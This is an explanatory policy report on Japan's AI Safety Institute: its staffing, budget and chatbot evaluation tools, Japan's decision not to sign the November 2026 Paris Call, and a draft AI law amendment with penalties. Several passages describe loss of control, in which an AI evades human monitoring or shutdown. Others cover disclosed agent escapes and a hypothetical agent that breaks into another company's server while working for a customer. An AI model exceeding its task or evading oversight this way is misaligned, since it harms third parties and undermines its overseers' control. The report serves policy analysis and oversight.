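The institute's structure is complicated for its size. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five technical bodies, one of which houses the secretariat. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurer Sompo. In its annual report, the institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and complains that its partners' different rules on handling information make it hard to respond quickly. A developer thinking of sharing an unreleased model would probably worry about those rules too.

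### Staff and money

J-AISI had roughly 30 staff in late 2025, when the government drafted a plan to double that number "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). On December 19, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, as in Britain.

The institute's staff has grown slowly so far. In February 2026 Kenji Hiramoto, then its secretary general, told Mynavi News that it had about 20 full-time staff and 10 who also held other posts (*日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI*, 2026). The Cabinet Office put the total at 31 in April, and J-AISI does not appear to have published a higher figure since. The official roadmap projects 60 staff in the fiscal year to March 2027 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half of Takaichi's number.

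To reach 60 staff, J-AISI is hiring researchers and engineers, and the Cabinet Office has asked ministries to lend it about 13 officials. Five would work on sector guidelines, data quality and certification, three on AI security and three on administration. The officials would stay for only one or two years and take much of what they had learned with them.

J-AISI's budget has grown much faster than its staff. The institute received ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. A year later the government set aside ¥8.8 billion, 23 times as much, to strengthen it. At the exchange rates on the Cabinet Office's slides, ¥8.8 billion is nearly six times CAISI's annual budget and about two-thirds of UK AISI's.

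The comparison makes Japan's institute look better funded than it is, because the ¥8.8 billion is a one-off sum and some of it will pay a national laboratory to study robot safety. In April officials were still looking for a way to give the institute stable funding, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) discussion paper *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026).

In its plan for strengthening J-AISI, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry (経済産業省) concedes that the institute's staffing and budget are weak. Under the plan, the institute will pay private contractors to do much of the work. The targets for March 2027 are modest: one guide, one tool for testing the newest kinds of AI system, one evaluation program, three datasets and a design for a certification scheme.

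| | J-AISI | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | 31, some part-time (April 2026) | About 200 | About 30 in 2024; about 60 by J-AISI's count in March 2026 |
| **Target** | 60 in fiscal 2026, 100 by fiscal 2028; 200 is the prime minister's aim | 300 | 80 |
| **Money** | ¥380 million, then a one-off ¥8.8 billion | About £66 million a year (¥13 billion) | About $10 million a year (¥1.5 billion) |
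| **Tests of unreleased frontier models** | None published | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by agreement |

### What J-AISI produces

J-AISI writes mainly for companies that build AI into their products or use it in their business. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* explains what to check. A second guide covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In March 2025 J-AISI expanded that guide with detailed procedures and reports from a trial on a prototype. It has also published guides on data quality, AI incident response and the duties of a chief AI officer.

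More than 30 organisations take part in the institute's working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment. The groups try out evaluations on real uses of AI, because the same model can pose different dangers in a hospital and in a warehouse robot.

In September 2025 the institute released the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, a free, open-source tool for companies that lack the expertise to turn the guides into tests. A task force of about ten companies, including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft, then tried it and suggested improvements.

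Other organisations made some of the tools and data that J-AISI distributes. According to the Cabinet Office, the National Institute of Informatics created a dataset for making Japanese-language answers safer, which J-AISI supplied to other countries. NEC and other contractors built an automated checker for harmful output, which J-AISI then released. J-AISI's staff will learn less about how a test can go wrong if someone else builds it, though public bodies often buy in software. The Cabinet Office also noted in April that the institute was not checking models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions.

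### How one evaluation works

Suppose a Japanese bank wants to check a customer-service chatbot with the evaluation environment. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) describes the components of such a test. The bank and its numbers are invented.

1. The bank chooses what to test. J-AISI's guide offers ten perspectives: harmful output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. The bank starts with harmful output.
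2. It selects a ready-made set of questions or writes its own. Some might ask for help with fraud, for example.
3. The tool puts 200 questions to the chatbot and collects the answers.
4. Another AI model, the "evaluation AI", judges each answer against the guide's description of a safe system. For harmful output, the chatbot should be able to control offensive language and information about crime or terrorism.
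5. The bank's staff look at the results and decide whether the chatbot is good enough. J-AISI has set no pass mark, and the task force found that companies hesitate to adopt AI without clear thresholds.

If the evaluation AI marks four answers as harmful, the chatbot has a measured failure rate of 2%. The bank can use that figure to compare two products or to check whether a fix worked. It can also keep the record as evidence that it took reasonable care. Legal and business experts told the task force that this use would make the tool more valuable to companies.

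The result is weaker evidence of how safe the chatbot is. Even with no failures in 200 independent questions, the true failure rate on similar questions could be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The evaluation AI also makes mistakes. If four answers are harmful and it catches all of them but wrongly flags 3% of the other 196, it will report about ten failures, six of which are false alarms. The task force suggested using several evaluation AIs and comparing their judgments, which should help unless they all share the same bias.

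A determined attacker would also do more than ask single questions, and the task force wants to look further at attacks that unfold over several messages. It also found too few ready-made datasets for different uses. Another weakness of fixed question sets is that a model may have seen the questions during training. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), one of J-AISI's partners, is working on a platform that continually checks models with borderline questions. NICT and the companies Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet hope to have it running in the next fiscal year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

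This kind of evaluation suits a bank that is buying a chatbot, but the bank's regulator would learn very little from it about whether a frontier model could break into the bank. Testing this requires simulated networks like the British cyber ranges. The UK AI Security Institute has been measuring models' hacking ability since 2023, so it can compare each new model with earlier ones, but J-AISI has no comparable record.

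### Three levels of access

What an institute can find out also depends on how much a developer lets it see.

| Access | What a tester can learn | Has J-AISI done it? | Does J-AISI have a right to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A public model through its ordinary interface** | How the product behaves for customers | Yes, in joint exercises with other institutes | It needs no special right |
| **A model before release, with safeguards removed** | What the model can do at its most dangerous, while the developer can still change it | No published case | No |
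| **A company's internal practice** | Whether the developer follows its own safety and security rules | No published case | No |

When a model tested through its ordinary interface refuses to write an attack program, the tester cannot tell whether the model is unable to write one or a safeguard stopped it. If a safeguard stopped it, someone may eventually find a way round that safeguard.

Testers who get the model without safeguards, as CAISI often does, can measure the skill directly. J-AISI's memorandum with Anthropic covers exchanging information and developing evaluation tools and benchmarks. In April the Cabinet Office said it wanted J-AISI to evaluate new products from companies that had signed memoranda. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party goes further and wants developers around the world to commission J-AISI to test frontier models before launch. Both ideas depend on the developers'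 consent.

J-AISI could do some testing without developers' cooperation by using downloadable models. Anyone with a copy of such a model can retrain it to remove the safeguards. J-AISI would need engineers and computing power, and the ¥8.8 billion is partly for computing power and a dedicated test facility. The results would not apply to the closed American models that worry Japanese banks most. But J-AISI's staff would gain experience, and without it developers have little reason to give them an unreleased model to test.

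Testing a finished model will not reveal a company's internal practice, such as who can copy the model, what went wrong during training and whether managers overruled their own safety staff. Two of J-AISI's ten perspectives, data quality and verifiability, also depend largely on records that outsiders cannot see. A company can use the guide to examine itself, but J-AISI cannot demand those records from a developer in Japan or abroad.

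### The July 2026 revision of the AI Basic Plan

The cabinet approved the second AI Basic Plan on July 14, 2026, less than seven months after the first. The arrival of models such as Claude Mythos prompted the early revision, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026).

Under the new plan, translated in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), J-AISI is to collect information on the cybersecurity performance of AI models and evaluate it. More broadly, it is to evaluate "highly capable frontier AI" proactively to deter threats to national security. These tasks go considerably beyond guides for chief AI officers. As recently as the spring, one of the government's expert advisers thought it debatable whether J-AISI should deal with national security at all.

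The plan also commits the government to hiring more technical specialists for J-AISI, building an evaluation environment for it, and making sure that ministries use its findings in their rules and guidelines. The December plan included a promise to double the staff immediately, but the new passage on staffing gives no number.

The cabinet is relying on closer cooperation with AI developers and foreign government agencies for access and expertise. *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*, a Jiji Press report carried by Nation Thailand, describes this cooperation as the way to expand J-AISI's capabilities substantially. The plan gives the institute no right to see a model, so J-AISI still has to persuade American developers and American or British officials to help.

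The cabinet also adopted the aim of "AI Sovereignty". It wants Japan to be able to choose and operate AI it trusts whenever it needs to, without depending too heavily on any one country or company. The government intends to protect defence, public administration and critical infrastructure from supply disruptions. It calls this sovereignty "open" and plans to share the work with like-minded countries, while making others more reliant on Japanese chips, materials and equipment.

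Japan can have sovereignty in this sense without building a rival to Claude or GPT. The cabinet emphasised "vertical AI", built for particular industries, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. One of its advisers had warned that Japan was unlikely to win a direct contest over foundation models with countries that were years ahead and had vastly larger budgets. Specialising seems sensible given the gap in investment. Japan attracted $1.11 billion of AI investment in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University figures in 聯合新聞網's *日本修訂AI基本計畫 著重危機管理與主權AI*.

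But the plan does not reduce Japan's dependence on American frontier models, and may increase it in the short run. Under the same document, the government is to use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its most important systems. Until Japanese developers can supply such models, the government's cyber defences will rely partly on the foreign companies whose models J-AISI is supposed to assess.

### Is the institute too small?

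The government is spending far more on building AI than on checking it. Its AI budget for fiscal 2026 is ¥502.7 billion, according to 内閣府's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. Of this, ¥455.9 billion is for developing AI and ¥43.8 billion is for using it, which leaves about ¥3 billion for governance and everything else. One project, a foundation model for robots and other machines, gets ¥387.3 billion. Governance received more in the December 2025 package. A 内閣府 slide shows ¥24 billion for governance, including the money for J-AISI, and ¥360.5 billion for development.

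Hiramoto responds to criticism of J-AISI's small size by saying that it gets a lot done. He told Mynavi News that its 30 or so people handle security, research and teaching materials and publish many guides and tools, and that other countries see them as a very hard-working team. J-AISI's list of publications supports his claim about its output. But the Cabinet Office's criticism was that J-AISI could not evaluate models, which publishing more guides would not fix.

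The Cabinet Office's proposal is a stronger reply. It would combine in-house testing, as in Britain and the United States, with EU-style rules and the open-source, research-led approach of Singapore, Canada and South Korea. Companies and national research bodies would help write the benchmarks that the government would use in its own assessments. Some of those bodies already have experts in AI safety, so J-AISI would not have to match UK AISI's headcount.

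A network of partners should work well for Japanese-language tests and industry guides, which benefit from wide participation and need little secrecy. It is poorly suited to testing an unreleased model, which requires a small group that can keep secrets, because the partners have different information rules. The Cabinet Office hopes security clearances will help. It also admits that J-AISI does not direct the research bodies' work and only uses what they produce.

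Pay is another obstacle. J-AISI says limits on public-sector pay make it hard to recruit in a field that is already short of people. The Liberal Democratic Party has asked the government to let the institute pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants. Without that change, J-AISI may struggle to fill the 60 posts even if they are funded.

The timetable for staffing J-AISI is also slow. The Cabinet Office set out its roadmap in April 2026, and J-AISI is due to have 100 staff by the end of fiscal 2028. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that pace lasted, the length would double about seven times between those two dates.

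J-AISI probably has enough resources to test Japanese products and, if it can hire the engineers, downloadable models. It has far less than it would need to evaluate frontier AI for national security. Takaichi's 200 people would narrow the skills gap, but they would still need a developer's permission to test a closed model before its release.

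## Why did Japan decline to sign the Paris Call of November 2026?

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined six governments in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a French-sponsored declaration. The companies' promises included support, with some qualifications, for testing by independent evaluators. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke at the meeting that produced the declaration, but Japan did not sign it. Her government said it was too early to settle on a particular approach. The main reason is probably that Japan had not finished reviewing its own AI law. Japan may also have been deferring to Washington, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

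### The meeting

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many of them by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom attended, according to a French communiqué that the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color summarised. The United Nations and the OECD sent representatives, and the United States sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who in May had promised Japan access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Company delegates included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that the list of participants included no official representative of the EU, which has the strictest AI law.

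### What the signatories promised

The French presidency published the declaration that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Under its first heading, governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to hacking, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them. The text gives a supporting role to the Network, to which J-AISI belongs.

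The second heading concerns responsibility. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose. They also promise to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise the need for laws that make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The third heading covers warnings. Signatories promise to share information about serious incidents and to work towards classifying them the same way. Governments also promise whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting dangers.

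Nobody can enforce the declaration, which has no timetable and no penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Signatories set no shared limits on how much risk is acceptable. Developers promise to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already chooses its own testers could probably go on doing so.

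The Call commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This clause would have been awkward for Japan because it had no binding safety standards for frontier models in November, and J-AISI has no regulatory powers. Officials could have signed and then recognised fairly undemanding standards, since the text leaves the choice to each country. But journalists and opposition politicians would soon have asked which standards the government meant and who would oversee them.

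Japan lost little practical benefit by not signing. The developers did not limit their promises to signatories, so J-AISI can still cite those promises when it asks for access to a model. Its case would be stronger if the Japanese government had made the matching promises.

### Who signed

The six governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Al Bayan and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) list the same six. The Canadian statement also names ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia and Sakana AI. Sakana AI is a Tokyo start-up, so a Japanese company accepted commitments that the Japanese government did not. Four civil society groups also signed. Google, Meta and the Chinese government did not sign, according to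 Stanciuc.

*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on the Dutch government's website, also lists Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone as signatories and omits Sakana AI. This is almost certainly a mistake. The nine countries on the Dutch list are France and the eight whose leaders attended, so someone probably copied the attendance list. Japan's chief cabinet secretary confirmed on November 10 that Japan had not signed, and Stanciuc still counted six governments that evening.

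The British government acted much as Japan's did. Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the meeting, offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute and said he would put AI high on the agenda of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He did not sign, and his government does not appear to have explained why. The US government does not appear to have signed or given a reason either, although three of the largest American AI developers signed.

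### What Takaichi and Kihara said

Takaichi joined by video at 10 p.m. Tokyo time and posted an account of her remarks on X the same night. ASCII.jp (2026), a Japanese technology news site, reproduces the post in full. She said that frontier AI was creating unprecedented opportunities but also new security challenges, and she named misuse, for example in cyberattacks, and loss of control. ASCII.jp explains loss of control as an AI system evading human efforts to monitor or stop it, which makes control extremely hard to regain. Takaichi said international cooperation was indispensable because the effects cross borders.

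Explaining where Japan differed, she said it shared the goal of making frontier AI safe, but there could be various ways of achieving that, "including how supervision should work". She said governments should discuss them further with both innovation and risk in mind. She described the Hiroshima AI Process as the common foundation of international AI governance and said she would urge other countries to use it effectively. She also said Japan was reviewing its AI law and related rules, and would cooperate on assessing risks and sharing information.

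Takaichi accepted the Call's account of the danger, including loss of control, and backed its first and third headings in general terms. Her reservation was about supervision, which falls under the second heading.

Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara gave the official reason at his press conference the next day. According to ASCII.jp, he said the government was considering its response in light of international discussions and should not prejudge any specific approach at this point. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports the same reasoning. Kihara did not criticise the Call, which remains open to new signatories, or rule out signing it later.

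He also had to explain why Takaichi had attended. He said the French had sent notice of the meeting in the second half of the previous week, and the government thought it important to present Japan's thinking and its work on AI. Jiji Press notes that Takaichi was under criticism for missing a 9:30 p.m. video conference of G7 leaders on October 2. She therefore had a domestic reason to be seen at the French meeting, whatever she thought of the document.

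### The Paris statement of February 2025

Japan had signed an earlier French declaration on AI that the United States and Britain did not sign. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, 58 countries backed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) lists Japan as a signatory, along with India, China, Australia and the EU. The signatories called for a global dialogue on AI governance and warned against market concentration, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

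The American and British governments had different objections to the Paris AI summit statement. Vice President J.D. Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could hold the industry back. The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The objection about national security would not apply to the Paris Call, which is largely about security.

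| | Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **France, the Netherlands, Norway** | Signed | Signed |
| **Japan** | Signed | Took part, did not sign |
| **United Kingdom** | Refused | Took part, did not sign |
| **United States** | Refused | Took part through Bessent, did not sign |
| **European Union** | Signed | No official representative listed, did not sign |
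| **China** | Signed | Did not sign |

Japan signed the French-backed document in 2025, but in 2026 it joined the United States and the United Kingdom in declining to sign the Paris Call. The two documents had different requirements. A government could sign the 2025 document without changing how it supervised AI companies, so Japan gave up very little by signing it.

### The G7 ministers' meeting and the planned summit

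On October 20, less than three weeks before the Paris meeting, Japan discussed much of the same material with the other G7 countries, including the United States, at an online meeting of digital and technology ministers chaired by France. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the chair's statement from the Japanese government's translation. The statement covers risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and from unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The ministers also discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before a model goes on the market.

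According to the statement, the G7 countries need to coordinate how they understand risks and share information about incidents. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that the ministers also agreed to consider common methods of risk assessment. The G7 currently divides AI security among officials responsible for digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, so the ministers raised the possibility of a new high-level group, but they did not decide to create one.

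The October statement was easier for Japan to accept than the Call. It recommends cooperating voluntarily with developers and using existing bodies, such as the Network, the OECD and the main standards organisations, and it builds on the Hiroshima process. Internal affairs minister Hisayuki Fujii told his colleagues that the process had to respond quickly to new risks. The process has grown since last year, with 31 organisations reporting in the latest round, up from 19 in the first, and 70 countries and regions in the Friends Group. The number of Japanese companies reporting has stayed at seven.

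Takaichi also wants to host a global AI summit. The Liberal Democratic Party called for one soon in its emergency proposal of December 19, 2025, to promote Japan's idea of trustworthy AI abroad. Macron welcomed the plan when he met Takaichi on April 1, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Britain promised in June to help with a summit that would follow Switzerland's in 2027. Takaichi told the Paris meeting that Japan would hold it soon, but her government does not appear to have announced a date.

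As a prospective summit host, Japan has some reason to stay out of the Call when several important guests have not signed it. Japan might also want the main declaration on frontier AI to come from its own summit. Neither Takaichi nor Kihara has linked the summit to the decision on the Call, so these motives are a guess.

### How well the explanations fit

Kihara said the notice was short, but he was explaining Takaichi's attendance, not the refusal to sign. Japanese officials had a few days at most to consult several ministries. The text may also have been changing until a late stage, since the French version includes "verification" among the urgent tasks and the Canadian version does not.

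Japan had chances to discuss the subject with France, however. Senior diplomats from the two countries met in Paris on June 19 for a new dialogue on AI, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials also discussed AI security in Tokyo on November 5, four days before the meeting, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). The French may not have shown them a draft on either occasion, but the Call stayed open for signature, and Japan does not appear to have joined by early December. A lack of time could explain why Japan did not sign on November 9, but it is unlikely to explain the weeks that followed.

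Official statements better support the explanation that Japan preferred the Hiroshima process. Takaichi defended the process at the meeting, as Fujii had in October. In a message to the Friends Group in March, Takaichi traced Japan's leadership on AI rules back to a G7 meeting in 2016, when she was communications minister. 春夏冬 explains that building on existing work serves Japan's national interest because Japan can bring a framework it already runs, whereas if governments start a new body, they will first have to compete over its design and leadership.

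But the Call does not reject the Hiroshima process. Its signatories list the process first among the efforts that laid the groundwork for it, and promise to build on existing frameworks. Japan and France had also endorsed the process in their joint statement in April. Japan could have signed the Call and presented it as a continuation of its own work. Its attachment to the process helps explain why it saw no urgent need for a new text, but probably wouldn't have been enough to stop it from signing.

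The law review is the explanation that best fits the official statements. Takaichi mentioned it to the meeting, and Kihara's refusal to prejudge a specific approach makes most sense if the government had not yet chosen one. In the same month, a government working group was considering safety duties for developers and orders that the state could enforce. Signing a promise of strict compliance under official oversight would have given supporters of these measures an argument before ministers had decided.

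Neither official said that the review prevented Japan from signing, so the connection is an inference, though a modest one. There is a precedent against it, since Japan joined the Paris summit statement in February 2025, the same month that the cabinet sent its AI bill to parliament. But that statement had no clause on compliance or oversight, and the bill was already written, whereas in November 2026 the government was still deciding what the law should require.

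Japan may have declined to sign to avoid parting from Washington, but no official has said so and the evidence is circumstantial. After the June order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, Japanese ministers knew how much their access depended on American goodwill, and Bessent, whose help they might need again, was at the meeting. They had far less to lose in February 2025, when they signed a text that the Americans rejected. A week after the Call, Japan agreed to work with the United States, Britain and others on AI supply chains, according to the headline of *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026). That agreement suggests good relations but does not explain why Japan declined to sign.

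Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had similar reasons for caution, as NATO members whose companies also use American models, but they signed anyway. The US government had sent a cabinet member to the meeting and let American companies sign, so it can hardly have regarded the Call as hostile. Japan was also still building ties in Europe, and on October 28 it agreed with Germany to start a high-level dialogue on AI, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*.

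If the law review is the main obstacle, rather than deference to Washington, Japan should be able to sign once it has settled its new rules, even if the United States has not signed. If Japan has a law with enforceable safety duties and still waits for the United States to sign, deference will look like a much more likely explanation.

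## Why is Japan adding penalties to its AI law, and whose model does the draft follow?

A Japanese government panel outlined an amendment to the AI Promotion Act on November 27, 2026, less than three weeks after Japan declined to sign the Paris Call. Providers of the most capable AI services would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents, and those that defied the authorities could face penalties. Officials had found that some companies would not cooperate with investigations under the existing Act, while hackers were making more use of AI. The draft's scope and reporting duties draw heavily on those of California and the EU. Its penalties follow an older Japanese pattern, in which the state punishes a company for ignoring an official request or order rather than for the original lapse.

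### From guidance to a draft bill

As late as April 2026, Japan's AI policy imposed no fines or mandates, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026). The government's guidelines under the AI Promotion Act encourage everyone involved with AI to take appropriate measures but don't define "appropriate".

In the same month, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party warned that the EU could obtain information from AI developers that Japan could not. A developer faces no penalty for withholding documents from Japanese officials investigating under Article 16 of the Act. The party's May 19 white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (自由民主党, 2026), called for a shift from "strong or weak regulation" to "the design of trust", a phrase that could cover either guidance or fines.

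Cyberattacks then made the lack of information more pressing. In October, researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the internet runs on. Millions of hacking attempts followed, and some website operators had to shut down temporarily. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told officials to prepare stronger defences. CNA's *Japan to seek software vulnerability data from US AI firms*, citing the Nikkei newspaper, reports that the government planned to ask American AI developers for earlier warning of undisclosed software flaws. It had also asked Anthropic and OpenAI for wider access to their models. The government had no legal power to require the warnings or the access.

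The Cabinet Office's working group on the AI law first met on October 28. Its seven members are three professors, two practising lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, the big-business federation. Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The minutes, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, do not name the speakers. One member said Article 16 worked in some areas and not in others, and that the law might now need to require some disclosure. Another pointed out that the article deals with cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed, and asked whether the state should be able to demand a report when there is only a danger of harm. Members also noted that industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, so nothing covers the stage when a company develops and experiments with a model.

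On November 11 the officials supporting the group presented a first draft. They divided AI systems into those above and below a certain level of capability, and risks into a few specific ones and all the rest. They argued that only the specific risks of highly capable systems needed hard law, and that existing laws and guidelines could handle the other three combinations. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026), the Mainichi newspaper reported that the penalties were aimed at companies that ignored requests to correct a serious danger.

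A fuller version followed on November 18. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) describes it from the Cabinet Office's document. Officials disclosed in the document that the government had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. They did not identify the companies or the investigations, so outsiders cannot tell whether a foreign AI developer refused to discuss a dangerous model or a small Japanese firm ignored a questionnaire. The disclosure still weakens Kyoko Yoshinaga's argument that companies in Japan will follow guidance without legal pressure.

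The government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of the bill nine days later, a month after the working group first met. That is quick for a change of this size, but penalties had been proposed before. An Atsumi & Sakai newsletter describes an earlier Japanese AI bill, apparently the one the ruling party's project team proposed in 2024, under which companies could face fines or criminal penalties for breaching reporting duties or orders. The government dropped those provisions before the AI Promotion Act reached the Diet. The expert report behind the Act had recommended legislating only where companies' own efforts could not be expected to work, according to Law.asia's *Roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence in Japan*. By that standard, evidence that some companies would not answer questions was a reason to legislate.

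### Which risks and services the outline covers

The amendment would cover three kinds of danger: cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by an AI system that seriously disrupts society. Officials rejected a general law for all AI risks. Existing laws and guidelines would still apply to other risks, such as bias in a hiring tool.

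Providers would have to make their systems refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. They would also have to stop those systems from exceeding their tasks, for example by breaking into another company's servers, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which relays a Kyodo report. Such a break-in closely resembles the escapes by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed and that the European Commission is examining.

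Infobae, drawing on several news reports, gives the fullest account of the November 27 text. It also mentions a possible duty for companies to check the identity or attributes of people who use AI with strong hacking abilities. Developers already do something similar when they restrict such models to approved organisations. The technical details of all these duties would go into government guidelines, so officials could change them without returning to the Diet as models improved.

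The law would apply only to services that meet two tests. A service's model would need to be highly capable, perhaps measured by the computation used to train it, and the service would need enough users in Japan to pose a risk there. Officials have not set a figure for either. They are considering an exemption for specialised services with little potential for harm. They are also wary of imposing the full duties on a company that builds another firm's model into its product, since the supplier is better placed to make the model safe. The penalties would not apply to people who use AI.

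The test for domestic use gives Japan a reasonable legal basis for regulating a foreign company, but it is a poor measure of danger. Someone abroad could attack a Japanese bank with a model that nobody in Japan uses. Developers also tend to restrict their most dangerous models to a few customers. Only about 200 organisations worldwide had access to Claude Mythos Preview in June, so a threshold of a million Japanese users would have excluded the model that alarmed Japan's banks. Officials could avoid this by setting a low threshold for very capable models or counting all of a company's users together.

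Downloadable models pose a related problem. The November 18 draft applies to those who provide AI as a service, but a developer can publish a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, and let others run it. Members of the working group raised the case of an open-weight model whose developer nobody can identify. Published accounts of the outline do not explain who would be responsible for such a model.

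The amendment would give J-AISI a larger role. It could carry out technical investigations, according to Infobae, but officials have not settled how far its role would extend. Nikkei had reported that inspectors could visit the premises of companies with weak safeguards, but in the November 27 text the government promises only to consider whether this power is necessary and, if so, to limit it and protect trade secrets. Inspections would help J-AISI learn about a developer's internal practice, which it cannot do now, but most of the relevant offices and computers are in the United States, where Japanese inspectors have no authority.

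The amendment would not determine who compensates the victims of an AI incident. A separate panel, also chaired by Shishido, started work on liability on November 24 and aims to report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*.

### From an incident to a penalty

Suppose the Diet passes the outline largely unchanged, and an American developer sells an AI agent to businesses in Japan. While working for a customer in Nagoya, the agent breaks into another company's server and copies its files.

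1. The developer's model is capable enough, and has enough Japanese users, for the law to apply. The developer's location in California makes no difference.
2. The developer discovers the break-in on the morning of June 1 and must tell the Japanese government. If Tokyo adopts a 72-hour deadline, the report is due on the morning of June 4. With a 15-day deadline, the developer has until June 16.
3. Officials ask for the agent's activity records and an account of its safeguards. If the developer refuses, it can already face a penalty.
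4. J-AISI may examine the evidence and advise on whether the safeguards were adequate.
5. The government recommends a correction, such as blocking the agent from systems outside its customer's network. The developer breaks no order if it does nothing at this point.
6. If it ignores the recommendation without a valid reason, the government orders it to act.
7. If it disobeys the order, it can face a penalty.

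A developer that answers every question and fixes the fault at the fifth step therefore pays nothing under the amendment, however much damage its agent did. It might still owe the victim compensation under other laws.

It is unclear whether a company could be penalized for failing to report an incident in the first place. The November 18 draft lists penalties for breaching reporting duties as well as orders, whereas Infobae mentions only companies that defy an order or an official request for a report. The bill needs to settle this, because if companies could keep quiet about an incident without risking a penalty, officials would often not know to request a report.

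Officials also have not defined what counts as a "valid reason" for ignoring a recommendation. An American developer might say that the US government had forbidden it to disclose a security finding. Japan would then have to decide whether to penalise the developer for obeying that order.

The penalty would also be difficult to collect from some foreign providers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have offices in Japan that officials can contact, and business there to protect. A small foreign provider with no office in Japan could more easily ignore the whole procedure. The EU and South Korea require certain foreign providers to appoint a local representative, but accounts of the Japanese outline mention no such duty. One member of the working group warned that Japanese companies would bear most of the burden if the state could not enforce the rules abroad.

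### Where the features come from

The working group compared the EU AI Act with American state laws, and the November 18 draft cites both as reasons to legislate. California and other states with frontier AI laws cover models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. California also limits its more extensive duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

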